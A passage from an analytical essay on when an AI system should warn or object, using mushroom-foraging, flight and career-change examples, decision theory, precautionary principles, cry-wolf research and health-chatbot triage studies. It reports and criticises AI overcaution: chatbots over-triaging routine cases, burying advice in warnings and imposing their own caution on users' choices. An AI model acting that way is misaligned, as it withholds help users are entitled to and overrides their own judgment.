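The assistant has to guess *L* and *B*, which describe what matters to the user. Its advice to the forager would stay the same even if some of those guesses were far off. If the dinner were worth ten times as much, the threshold would rise only from 0.5% to 0.6%. If *L* were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would be 5.1% and the assistant should object softly. But the forager's life would then be worth less than three years of dinners, while an annoying warning would still be as bad as losing ten. Lowering *A* to a more realistic 1 would bring the threshold back to about 0.6%.

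The career changer's threshold is much less stable. If the harm to this potter from a bad result were 20 rather than 5, the threshold would drop from 50% to 20%. If the harm were only 2, because the potter doesn't mind being poor, it would rise to 71%. An assistant that fills in its own idea of a good life will get a precise threshold that has little to do with the user, so it would do better to ask what the user would regret.

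People's habits aren't a very reliable guide to *L* either. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes finding an ingredient missing while cooking and deciding whether to drive to the shops. He says he wouldn't seriously consider the risk of a fatal accident, so the drive would be poor evidence of how he trades a small risk of death against a better dinner, though an economist might read it that way.

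The assistant must also guess *r*, the extra share of foragers that a firm warning persuades to drop the plan. At a 5% suspicion, firmness is not worth it if it persuades fewer than about 2 extra foragers in 100. If firm warnings make people more determined to go ahead, *r* is negative, and firmness does harm in the cases where dropping the plan would be wise.

A high *r* isn't always good. Some foragers would skim past the odds in a soft reply, and a firm one makes them notice. Others have read the odds, thought about them and decided the dinner is worth the risk. If firmness mainly changes the minds of the second group, the assistant is replacing their values with its guess. The formula counts both groups the same way, so an assistant that uses it should press much less once a user has clearly understood the danger.

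### Tiny chances of enormous harms

As *L* grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero. Suppose a user wants help with a sourdough starter, and the assistant can't rule out that the culture will mutate into a plague that kills all 8 billion people. At 10,000 per life, *L* is 80 trillion. With *A* and *r* as before, the threshold is below one in a trillion. An assistant that gave the plague a one-in-a-trillion chance would therefore have to warn firmly against baking bread, and it could construct a similar scenario for almost any request.

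*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the best-known version of this problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named. A mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal reasonably objects that the bigger the promised sum, the less likely the mugger is to have it. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected profit is nearly 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. In Smith's version, which is closer to a warning, a stranger threatens a nuclear strike that will kill billions unless he gets the wallet. If the chance of the strike is one in a billion, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation.

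Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a large enough good, however tiny, is better than a guaranteed smaller good (Kosonen, *Expected Value Fanaticism*). The equivalent view about harms is the one that matters for warnings.

One reply is that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. This is plausible for the forager, since no one else will eat the meal and *L* can't exceed what one life is worth to them. It is much less plausible for harms to many people. If a million deaths were already as bad as anything could be, a 1% chance of a billion deaths would be better than a 1.001% chance of a million. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially skeptical that badness has a limit, because further years of a bad life don't seem to matter less than the earlier ones. Kosonen adds that a very high limit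 can still give results that look fanatical.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would count them as zero whatever is at stake. The sourdough plague would then no longer count, but someone has to choose the cutoff, and any choice seems arbitrary. Smith also shows that the answer can depend on how people describe the danger. In his example, 1 house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of it blue and half brown. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, a homeowner who wants to drill can ignore the risk of each type, which is 1 in 20,000, but not the combined risk of 1 in 10,000.

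If an assistant's 5% suspicion is spread over twenty deadly species at 0.25% each, and it compares each one with the 0.5% threshold for a firm objection, it will never be firm. It should add the probabilities first. The same problem arises across conversations. An assistant that ignores a one-in-a-million chance of death in each of 100 million conversations has ignored about 100 deaths. Describing outcomes in more or less detail won't always solve the problem, since every exact way that a dinner might go is very improbable. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which ones to keep, and that one kind of procedure brings back the fanatical verdicts.

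Smith suggests deciding which outcomes to ignore by how abnormal they are instead of how improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive would need one, such as failed brakes. Suppose instead that someone puts a single bullet in one of a million revolvers, picks a revolver at random and fires it at a person. A fatal shot would need no special explanation, and nobody should ignore that risk. Smith would let people ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes and weigh the rest by probability as usual. This sorts warnings rather well, since a plague from a jar of flour and water would need a special explanation and a death cap in a forager's basket would not.

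The view that people can ignore abnormal risks has a serious gap, which Smith admits. In one example, twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof will fall if any one of them fails. Each failure would be abnormal, so a collapse would be too, and on this view someone thinking of moving in could ignore it. But if each support has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a collapse is about 18%. A user's plan for a solo sailing trip might similarly depend on twenty pieces of equipment all working.

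Those who accept fanaticism can point out that rejecting it also has unappealing consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has one year left for certain. A devil offers to trade that year for a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, then offers a hundred years at very slightly worse odds, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night. Anyone who wants to stop somewhere must either turn down a vastly bigger reward because of a tiny drop in probability, or deny that when each deal is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

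An assistant can dismiss the possibility that baking sourdough will cause a plague without ruling it out. Nothing it knows suggests that baking makes a plague more likely than not baking does, and it could just as easily invent a story in which the starter leads someone to discover a cure. The two possibilities roughly cancel. This reasoning doesn't work against Smith's stranger, because the threat itself is at least slight evidence that refusing is more dangerous than giving in. A user could put the same kind of pressure on an assistant by pasting in a web page that claims a certain brand of yogurt will end civilization.

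## Precaution when no probability can be trusted

An assistant needs a probability to calculate an expected loss, but sometimes it has no estimate worth using. If a would-be potter writes only two sentences, the assistant can't tell whether the chance of failure is 20% or 80%. Choosing 50% would suggest that it knows more than it does. Language models also often misjudge their own confidence, so a precise number may mean very little.

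Precautionary rules are meant for making decisions without relying on a probability. They work well for the forager's mushrooms but are much less helpful for the potter, and some of them count against both leaving the job and staying in it.

### Known and unknown odds

Economists speak of risk when people know the probabilities and of ambiguity when they don't. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people treat the two differently. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on drawing a red ball than on drawing a black one. But if yellow wins as well, many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

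No single probability for black fits both choices. Someone who prefers betting on red to betting on black seems to think black is less likely. Adding yellow to both bets raises their chances equally, so they should still prefer the bet that includes red. Instead, they choose the bet with known odds both times, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow. Ellsberg called this behavior "deliberate and orderly" and thought a simple rule could describe it.

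The potter's odds are harder to estimate than the urn's, because a career change can turn out in ways that neither the potter nor the assistant has thought of, while the urn allows only three results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls this "ignorance", to distinguish it from cases where people know the possible outcomes but not their chances.

### Weak and strong precaution

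The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. It grew partly out of regret over cases like asbestos, whose danger regulators often disregarded because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. The proof came too late to prevent much of the damage.

The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on the environment, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that when serious or irreversible harm threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. An assistant that followed this couldn't keep quiet about the mushrooms merely because it was unsure of the species, but it would still have to decide how firmly to object.

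The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the principle's best-known critic, but he doesn't object to the weak version. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls it a truism, though a useful one against people who demand proof before acting. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem.

Strong versions go much further. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) says that when "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* treats the charter as the first international recognition of the strong form. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. By that standard, the potter should keep their job until they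 can show the pots will sell.

### When worst-case reasoning makes sense

Under maximin, the simplest precautionary rule, people choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one plan's outcome is worth either 7 or 6, depending on events, and another's is worth either 15 or 5. Under maximin, people choose the first plan because 6 is more than 5. They would choose it even if the second plan had a 99% chance of yielding 15, which is absurd.

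Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, draws on John Rawls to work out when it is reasonable to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probabilities, so people should use it only when they don't know the probabilities or their estimates are extremely insecure. Gardiner (2004) had already argued that fine-grained cost-benefit analyses of climate change are unreliable, partly because they require predictions about future societies that nobody can make.

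Maximin also ignores whatever a plan might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. That is acceptable only to someone who cares little about those gains and can live with the minimum. Even then, Gardiner requires that the rejected plans have outcomes the person couldn't accept. His everyday example is insurance. A household can bear the small loss of the premium, but an uninsured fire might ruin it.

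Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could veto any plan by inventing a disaster. Jeroen Hopster makes the same demand, and notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". It excludes the sourdough plague, but someone has to judge which dangers are realistic, and that takes some of the knowledge the rule was supposed to do without. David Resnik answers that plausibility is different from probability, and that precedent or analogy can make a threat plausible when nobody can say how likely it is. Precedent makes the mushroom danger plausible, since people have eaten death caps by mistake.

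| Condition | Forager | Traveller | Career changer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trust the probabilities | Yes, from a photograph alone | Yes in a chat, less so after an examination | Yes |
| The gain given up matters little | Yes, it's one dinner | Depends on the trip | No |
| Going ahead could end unacceptably | Yes | Yes | Depends on the person |
| The danger is realistic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

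The forager's case meets every condition of Gardiner's principle, so "don't eat these" is good advice even if the assistant has no idea whether its 5% is right. Whether the principle applies to the traveller depends on why they are flying. It supports telling them not to board with an unexplained pain in the calf if the trip is a weekend at the beach, but it doesn't apply if the trip is for a parent's funeral, because the gain then matters a great deal. The assistant may have to ask the reason for the trip before it can tell whether the principle applies.

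The career changer's case fails the test for precaution because the gain is the whole reason for the plan. Someone with debts and three children might well find the bad outcome unacceptable, but playing it safe would still mean giving up the life they want, which is a substantial loss. The minimum, staying in the office job, may not be acceptable either if the would-be potter can't face another twenty years of it.

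Gardiner claims that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigational systems match those intuitions better than any one rule could. Gardiner's conditions may still be useful to an assistant as a checklist, even if they don't define precaution.

### Judging a plan by the worst plausible probability

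An assistant often knows something about the odds, even if it can't settle on a number. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), gave a formal rule for such cases. Let *C* be the set of probability assignments that a person takes seriously, and *u* the value they give to each outcome. The value of a plan *f* is then

*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over every *P* in *C*, of the expected value of *u*(*f*) under *P*

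The person works out each plan's expected value under each set of odds, then chooses the plan whose lowest expected value is highest.

Judging each bet by its worst case explains the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn. The chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds, so a bet that pays $100 on black could be worth nothing, while the same bet on red is worth about $33. A bet on "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33 or so, while "black or yellow" is always worth about $67.

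Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people choose in this way if their preferences meet certain conditions. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking every pair of options consistently. A less familiar one is uncertainty aversion, which means that if a person finds two gambles equally good, they find a mixture of the two at least as good as either. Mixing spreads their exposure to unknown odds.

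Now suppose that the potter's chance of a bad result is somewhere between 20% and 80%. Compared with staying, leaving the job is worth 5 if it goes well and −5 if it goes badly. The expected value of leaving is therefore 3 if the chance of a bad result is 20%, and −3 if it is 80%. Under the rule, the assistant uses the lower value, −3. Staying is worth 0, so the assistant should advise against leaving.

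A larger payoff from success doesn't help much. If success were worth 15, leaving would have an expected value of 5 at even odds but −1 at an 80% chance of failure. Success has to be worth more than 20, four times the loss from failure, before the rule favors leaving. Few new businesses, moves abroad or first novels would meet that standard if nobody could rule out an 80% chance of failure. An assistant using the rule would object to most ventures, and most of all to those of users it knew least about, because its range of plausible odds would be widest for them. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, only the worst outcome would count, and the rule would reduce to maximin.

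These calculations assume that staying in the old job has a value of zero and carries no risk. But the employer might cut staff, or the potter might burn out or retire wishing they had tried. We can put both options on one scale, where zero is a life that this person would find just tolerable. Leaving is again worth 5 if it goes well and −5 if it goes badly. If staying is worth 3 or −5, and each option has a 20% to 80% chance of going badly, the lowest expected value is −3 for leaving and −3.4 for staying.

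The rule still works for ranking the two options, and leaving comes out slightly ahead. But an assistant deciding whether to object usually looks at one plan at a time. If it objects whenever a plan's worst expected value is below zero, it will tell the potter not to resign, and it will also tell a user in exactly the same position who writes "I've decided to stick it out" that staying is unwise.

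### Sunstein's objection and the replies

Sunstein objects to the strong precautionary principle because it gives no guidance, not because it leads to too much regulation. He understands it as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation also creates risks, so he argues that the principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between.

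Some of the risks come from losing benefits. A government that demands long testing of new medicines protects people from harmful drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Other risks come from whatever people do instead. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that strict limits on arsenic would make public water so expensive that people would dig private wells, whose water might contain more arsenic.

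An assistant can easily make the same mistake with the traveller. Someone who cancels a flight because of a sore calf might drive for fourteen hours instead. They would still spend hours sitting, with the added risk of a crash.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and dangers that come readily to mind more than others. They also concentrate on whichever problem is in front of them. A request for a resignation letter draws the assistant's attention to the dangers of leaving but not to those of staying. Losing a salary is also easier to picture than missing out on twenty years as a potter. Sunstein's remedy is to look at all the risks together, which for an assistant would mean asking how the user expects the next few years to go if they stay.

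Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone holds the version Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall says the attack tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. But most formulations mention serious harm, and case studies of past regulation suggest that the two risks are usually far from equal. The forager, for example, runs no comparable risk by eating pasta instead.

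Daniel Steel has a more constructive reply, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He builds each version of the principle from a level of harm, a level of knowledge and a recommended precaution, and requires them to be in proportion. A version must be consistent, so it can't recommend both for and against the same precaution. It must also be efficient, which means recommending cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

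Efficiency is good advice for an assistant. It favors scanning the leg over cancelling the trip, and selling pots at weekends over giving up pottery. Consistency removes the contradiction, but it may leave the potter with no recommendation. If leaving and staying both carry a plausible danger of about the same size, any version of the principle that rules out one will also rule out the other, and so fail Steel's test. Making no recommendation is probably correct, and better than forbidding both choices, but the potter still has to decide without help from the principle.

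In Per Sandin's analysis, a precaution is always a precaution against something. Staying in the job is a precaution against poverty, and leaving it is a precaution against regret, so the potter can't use "better safe than sorry" to choose between them.

Minimax regret is a cautious rule that also counts missed benefits. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) lists it with maximin as a form of precaution. The rule compares each result with the best the person could have had by choosing differently, then picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The forager could regret eating the mushrooms by 10,000 and throwing them away by 1, so the rule favors throwing them away. Using the first set of numbers, the potter could regret leaving by 5 and staying by 5, so the rule is indifferent. That seems much fairer to the potter than a firm objection. Sven Ove Hansson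 objects that minimax regret isn't really precaution, because precaution means avoiding the worst case and the rule sometimes picks an option that risks it.

Martin Peterson claims to have proved that every serious formulation of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. But his proof assumes that people can list every outcome and at least compare their likelihoods. Randall answers that the principle was meant for situations where they can't, and *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) notes that people generally apply it only when they can't make precise predictions.

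### Advising one adult

Much of the moral case for precaution depends on the fact that regulators make decisions for other people. One common defense extends the harm principle, which lets a government restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others, and usually only harm that the victims haven't accepted. Simon Caney argues for precaution on climate change partly on the grounds that the people who profit from the risk aren't the people who will suffer from it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) call the rule a political principle in their title, *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*.

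None of this applies to someone who picks, cooks and eats their own mushrooms, though it would if they were cooking for guests. The ordinary prudence behind buying insurance still applies, and it is enough to justify caution about the mushrooms. It gives much weaker support to a burden of proof. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version, arguing that it makes firms research the dangers of what they do. The public can reasonably expect a chemical company to provide some evidence of safety, but an assistant has no such claim to a business plan from the potter.

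An objection is much milder than a ban, so an assistant can act on weaker evidence than a regulator can. Sunstein mentions a version of the precautionary principle that would only require people who expose others to a risk to tell them about it, which is closer to an assistant's job. He also suggests matching the response to the evidence, with more research when it is weak, disclosure when it is stronger and controls when it is stronger still. An assistant shouldn't copy that scale exactly, because even faint signs that a mushroom is a death cap justify more than a suggestion to look into it.

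It also matters whose caution the assistant applies. Gilboa and Schmeidler's range of probabilities doesn't reflect only the evidence, because in their theorem it comes from the person's own preferences. A nervous person and a bold one could read the same facts about pottery and behave as if they had different ranges. If the assistant uses its own range, or is guided by its developer's fear of blame, it is advising the potter to act on someone else's caution.

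*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the range, and "subjectively rational" if it merely has the better worst case. If the forager's risk is anywhere between 1% and 9%, throwing the mushrooms away is better at every probability in that range. The assistant can say so firmly without assuming anything about the forager's attitude to ambiguity. For the potter, whose range is 20% to 80%, leaving the job is better than staying at some probabilities and worse at others. An objection would then depend on how much caution the potter wants, which is for the potter to decide.

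People who agree on the odds can still reasonably make different choices. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, imagines someone choosing between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10% chance. Success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99% chance, and failure in either career is worth 0. Music has a slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. But Buchak thinks a cautious person may give less weight to the better outcomes, for example by squaring their probabilities. Law is then worth about 0.98 and music 0.1.

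The potter's choice changes in the same way. At even odds, the expected value of leaving is zero. Someone who squares the chance of success would value leaving at −2.5, and someone bolder who takes the square root would value it at about 2.1. Buchak considers a wide range of these attitudes reasonable, but not all of them. Choosing law despite a 98% chance of succeeding in music would be overcautious, and choosing music with a 0.1% chance would be reckless.

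She advises presuming caution when a choice affects other people whose attitude is unknown. An assistant could start from this presumption with a stranger's basket of mushrooms. But it is a poor reason to keep pressing the potter, who can answer questions and is making the choice themselves.

Buchak also observes that attitudes to risk matter most in gambles that people take only once, because the results of a long series of similar gambles come close to the average. A developer whose assistant talks to thousands of potters may therefore naturally use expected value as a guide. But each potter has only one career to risk, and a good average does little for those who fail. Buchak's later *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown odds does. If so, the potter's feelings about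 failure should matter more to the assistant than the width of its own range of probabilities.

### Where precaution and expected harm disagree

The table gives the expected value of going ahead in each case, compared with dropping the plan. The ranges are invented. For the traveller, they are ranges for the chance of a clot in the leg. As before, one clot in ten leads to disaster on the flight.

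| Case | Range | At the lowest chance | At the best guess | At the highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | 1% to 9%, best guess 5% | −99 | −499 | −899 |
| Traveller | 2% to 30%, best guess 10% | 80 | −1 | −203 |
| Career changer | 20% to 80%, best guess 50% | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The assistant's choice of column makes no difference for the forager. Greg Bognar has argued that this is true wherever Gardiner's conditions hold, because someone who treats the unknown probabilities as equal and maximizes expected value will reach the same decision, so precaution adds nothing. Critics reply that equal probabilities are themselves made up and give a false sense of control. That is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but it doesn't change the advice, because almost any realistic chance of harm is too much when the gain is small and the harm is terrible.

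The traveller gets different advice if there is no time for a scan. The best guess falls short of the threshold for a firm "don't fly". At the top of the range, the chance of disaster on the flight is 3%, about twice the threshold, so a precautionary assistant would be firm. If a scan is available, both approaches recommend it. Even at a 30% chance of a clot, scanning first is worth 65 more than cancelling. (Plain maximin would have the traveller cancel without a scan, to save the cost of one that might find a clot anyway. That is a good reason not to use plain maximin.)

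In the potter's case, the assistant has no reason to object if it uses Gardiner's principle or calculates expected value from its best-guess probability. It has a reason only if it uses the worst plausible probability, because that rule ignores whether the gain matters to the person giving it up.

Even with mushrooms, the two approaches can lead to warnings of different strength. Suppose a photograph shows what look like ordinary chanterelles. The assistant's best guess is a 0.1% chance of something deadly, but it can't rule out 2%. The best guess is below the 0.5% threshold for a firm warning, so an assistant that uses it should mention the danger softly. If the assistant uses the worst plausible figure instead, it should warn firmly, and it would have to warn just as firmly about nearly every basket that anyone photographs.

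## The cost of false alarms

An assistant that warns firmly about nearly every basket will usually be warning someone about safe food. The threshold for a firm warning to a forager came out at about 0.5%, and when the assistant's suspicion is exactly that high, 199 baskets in 200 are harmless. But the formula covers one warning at a time, so any effect on later warnings is included only through a guess about *A*, the downside of being firm.

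A policy of warning can do badly even if each warning looks worthwhile. Suppose regular foragers send an assistant photographs of 1,000 baskets in one autumn. The assistant correctly gives 900 baskets a 1% chance of being deadly and the other 100 a 10% chance, both above the threshold, so 9 of the 900 and 10 of the 100 are deadly. If firmness persuades an extra 20 foragers in 100 not to eat what they picked, being firm about every basket prevents 3.8 poisonings, while being firm about only the riskiest 100 prevents 2.

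Suppose the foragers get tired of firm warnings, which then persuade only 10 in 100. Being firm about everything now prevents 1.9 poisonings, slightly fewer than the selective policy, and takes ten times as many firm warnings. With these numbers, being firm about everything is better unless the needless warnings roughly halve the effect of firmness.

### Do people stop listening?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes it in the town of Carnation, whose evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off for no reason. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, and nobody came. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real, although she knew waiting was probably wrong.

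About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, varies from place to place. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), a regression analysis of casualties from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%.

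They also estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. If so, the cry-wolf effect is large enough to cancel the benefit of being more cautious.

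This result is worrying because it concerns actual deaths, but Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a regression can't fully account for. Deadly tornadoes are also rare. Sutter and Simmons (2010) describe almost 21,000 tornadoes from the same years in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, of which 347 killed anyone and 41 caused half of all the deaths. A few storms could therefore strongly influence the estimate for deaths, though the estimate for injuries rests on many more storms.

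In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether false alarms change behavior by having people decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads. Participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, which gave some groups more false alarms than others. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect among the 354 participants. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that lowering the false-alarm ratio makes no significant difference to compliance. Both may be right if only large differences in the false-alarm ratio affect compliance.

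Adding a probability to the forecast made people more willing to follow the advice. This suggests that giving a forager honest odds, such as "1 in 20", may strengthen an assistant's warning. But the participants were deciding whether to salt imaginary roads, which is very different from giving up a dinner or a flight. They also made the same kind of decision repeatedly, which gave them an unusually good chance to learn how reliable the advice was.

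Lim and colleagues found no sign that actual false alarms made people complacent. In 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States and compared the answers with the share of each county's warnings that had been false. That share didn't correlate with how often people believed local warnings were false, and it didn't predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to have acted.

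The survey relied on people's memories of what they did. False alarm rates may also have differed too little between participants for it to detect an effect. The average participant lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false, and about 30% lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. In an earlier survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues discuss, people again didn't know their local false alarm rate, but those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

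The cry-wolf effect is probably real, but it looks modest and doesn't appear in every study. False alarms also waste time when everybody obeys them. Sutter and Simmons estimate that Americans spend 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings. They value this time at about $3 billion, nearly two thirds of the total yearly cost of tornadoes. Deaths account for just under 10%. The time estimate is presumably too high, because it counts everyone in a warned county for the whole warning, including people who carried on with their day.

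### How health chatbots trade the two errors

The best measurements of needless warnings from chatbots come from medicine, where researchers can compare a chatbot's advice with a doctor's. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A chatbot over-triages when it recommends more urgent care than the person needs, and under-triages when it tells someone with an emergency that they can wait.

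When older chatbots made triage errors, they mostly underestimated how urgently patients needed care. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a 2023 study of 37 cases from an emergency department, found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of them and was never too cautious. ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe advice in 22% and was too cautious in 3%.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health within days of its January 2026 launch, when it ran on gpt-5-mini thinking, using 60 written cases in 16 versions each. Among the clear-cut cases, the chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, telling people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that people could safely have watched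 at home. It told most of these people to book an ordinary appointment and sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 51.6% figure is shaky because it comes from only four written cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The chatbot missed no emergencies in a separate test with textbook cases such as stroke.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the four cases. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50% of the time when they answered in prose. But every prose answer counted as a failure had advised getting seen the same day, often with instructions about when to go to the emergency department instead. The graders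 had to turn that advice into a single letter, and they chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours".

Chatbots seem to be much more cautious about mental health. In March 2026, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. They made another 763 mistakes, and in every one of them the advice was too urgent. (Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own health assistant and wasn't among the companies whose models they tested.)

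*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, August 2026) tested 11 models on cases that reveal the patient's symptoms gradually. In some cases, the right reply is to ask a question before recommending anything. The table shows how often models missed urgent cases and how often they recommended too much care. The CARE-Bench rows come from tests without special instructions. The studies used different cases and definitions, so only the CARE-Bench rows are comparable with each other.

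| Study | Model | Urgent cases missed | Too much care recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% of emergencies | 64.8% of home-care cases |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 5.5% of emergencies | 53.8% of routine cases |
| Hua and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 43.1% |
| Hua and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 34.1% |
| Hua and colleagues | Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 6.5% |

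Reducing missed cases usually increases false alarms. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, GPT-5.5 missed 5.5% of the cases that needed a professional, down from 23.3%. But it also recommended needless care in 56.9% of the cases that didn't need a professional yet, up from 43.1%. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order, and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels of urgency.

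Results from Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that chatbots could stop exaggerating many minor problems without becoming less safe. They adjusted each chatbot's thresholds for urgency using its answers to one set of messages, then applied the new thresholds to other messages about the same cases. The chatbots became more accurate without missing more emergencies, though nobody has shown that this would work on new patients.

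More information can also reduce false alarms. ChatGPT Health told a man with a sore throat to see a doctor within 48 hours in 81% of its replies. When he mentioned a negative strep test and a normal blood count, it never gave that advice. But chatbots often don't ask for such information. When the right reply in CARE-Bench was a question, the models chose that reply only 19% of the time, or 33.5% with the extra instruction. An assistant that skipped the questions would serve the traveller with the sore calf badly.

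Some replies contain so many warnings that it is hard to tell what to do. In May 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply said to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of a dozen other symptoms. The questions that could have narrowed this down came last.

These over-triage rates give the share of less serious cases that set off an alarm. The false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that are false, also depends on how many users are seriously ill. GPT-5.5 recognized 84.3% of the urgent cases in CARE-Bench and wrongly called 18.3% of the others urgent. At those rates, if 50 of every 1,000 people who describe symptoms to it needed urgent care, it would give about 42 correct urgent warnings and 174 false ones. About four in five of its urgent warnings would be false, which is slightly worse than the ratio for tornado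 warnings.

### Whether each warning weakens the next

The case for holding back is that each needless warning makes people less likely to heed the others. "Please don't eat these" stands out partly because the assistant doesn't talk that way about everything. Most of the harm from a needless warning occurs in other conversations, so an assistant that judges each warning separately will give too many. Anthropic already discourages needless warnings because they are annoying, but if this argument is right, they could also make Claude less safe.

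Medical software gives some reason to worry that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. Hua and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians override a large share of medication alerts, and that many of those alerts are inappropriate. But a clinician may see the same kind of alert many times a day, so the finding may not apply as strongly to an assistant's objections.

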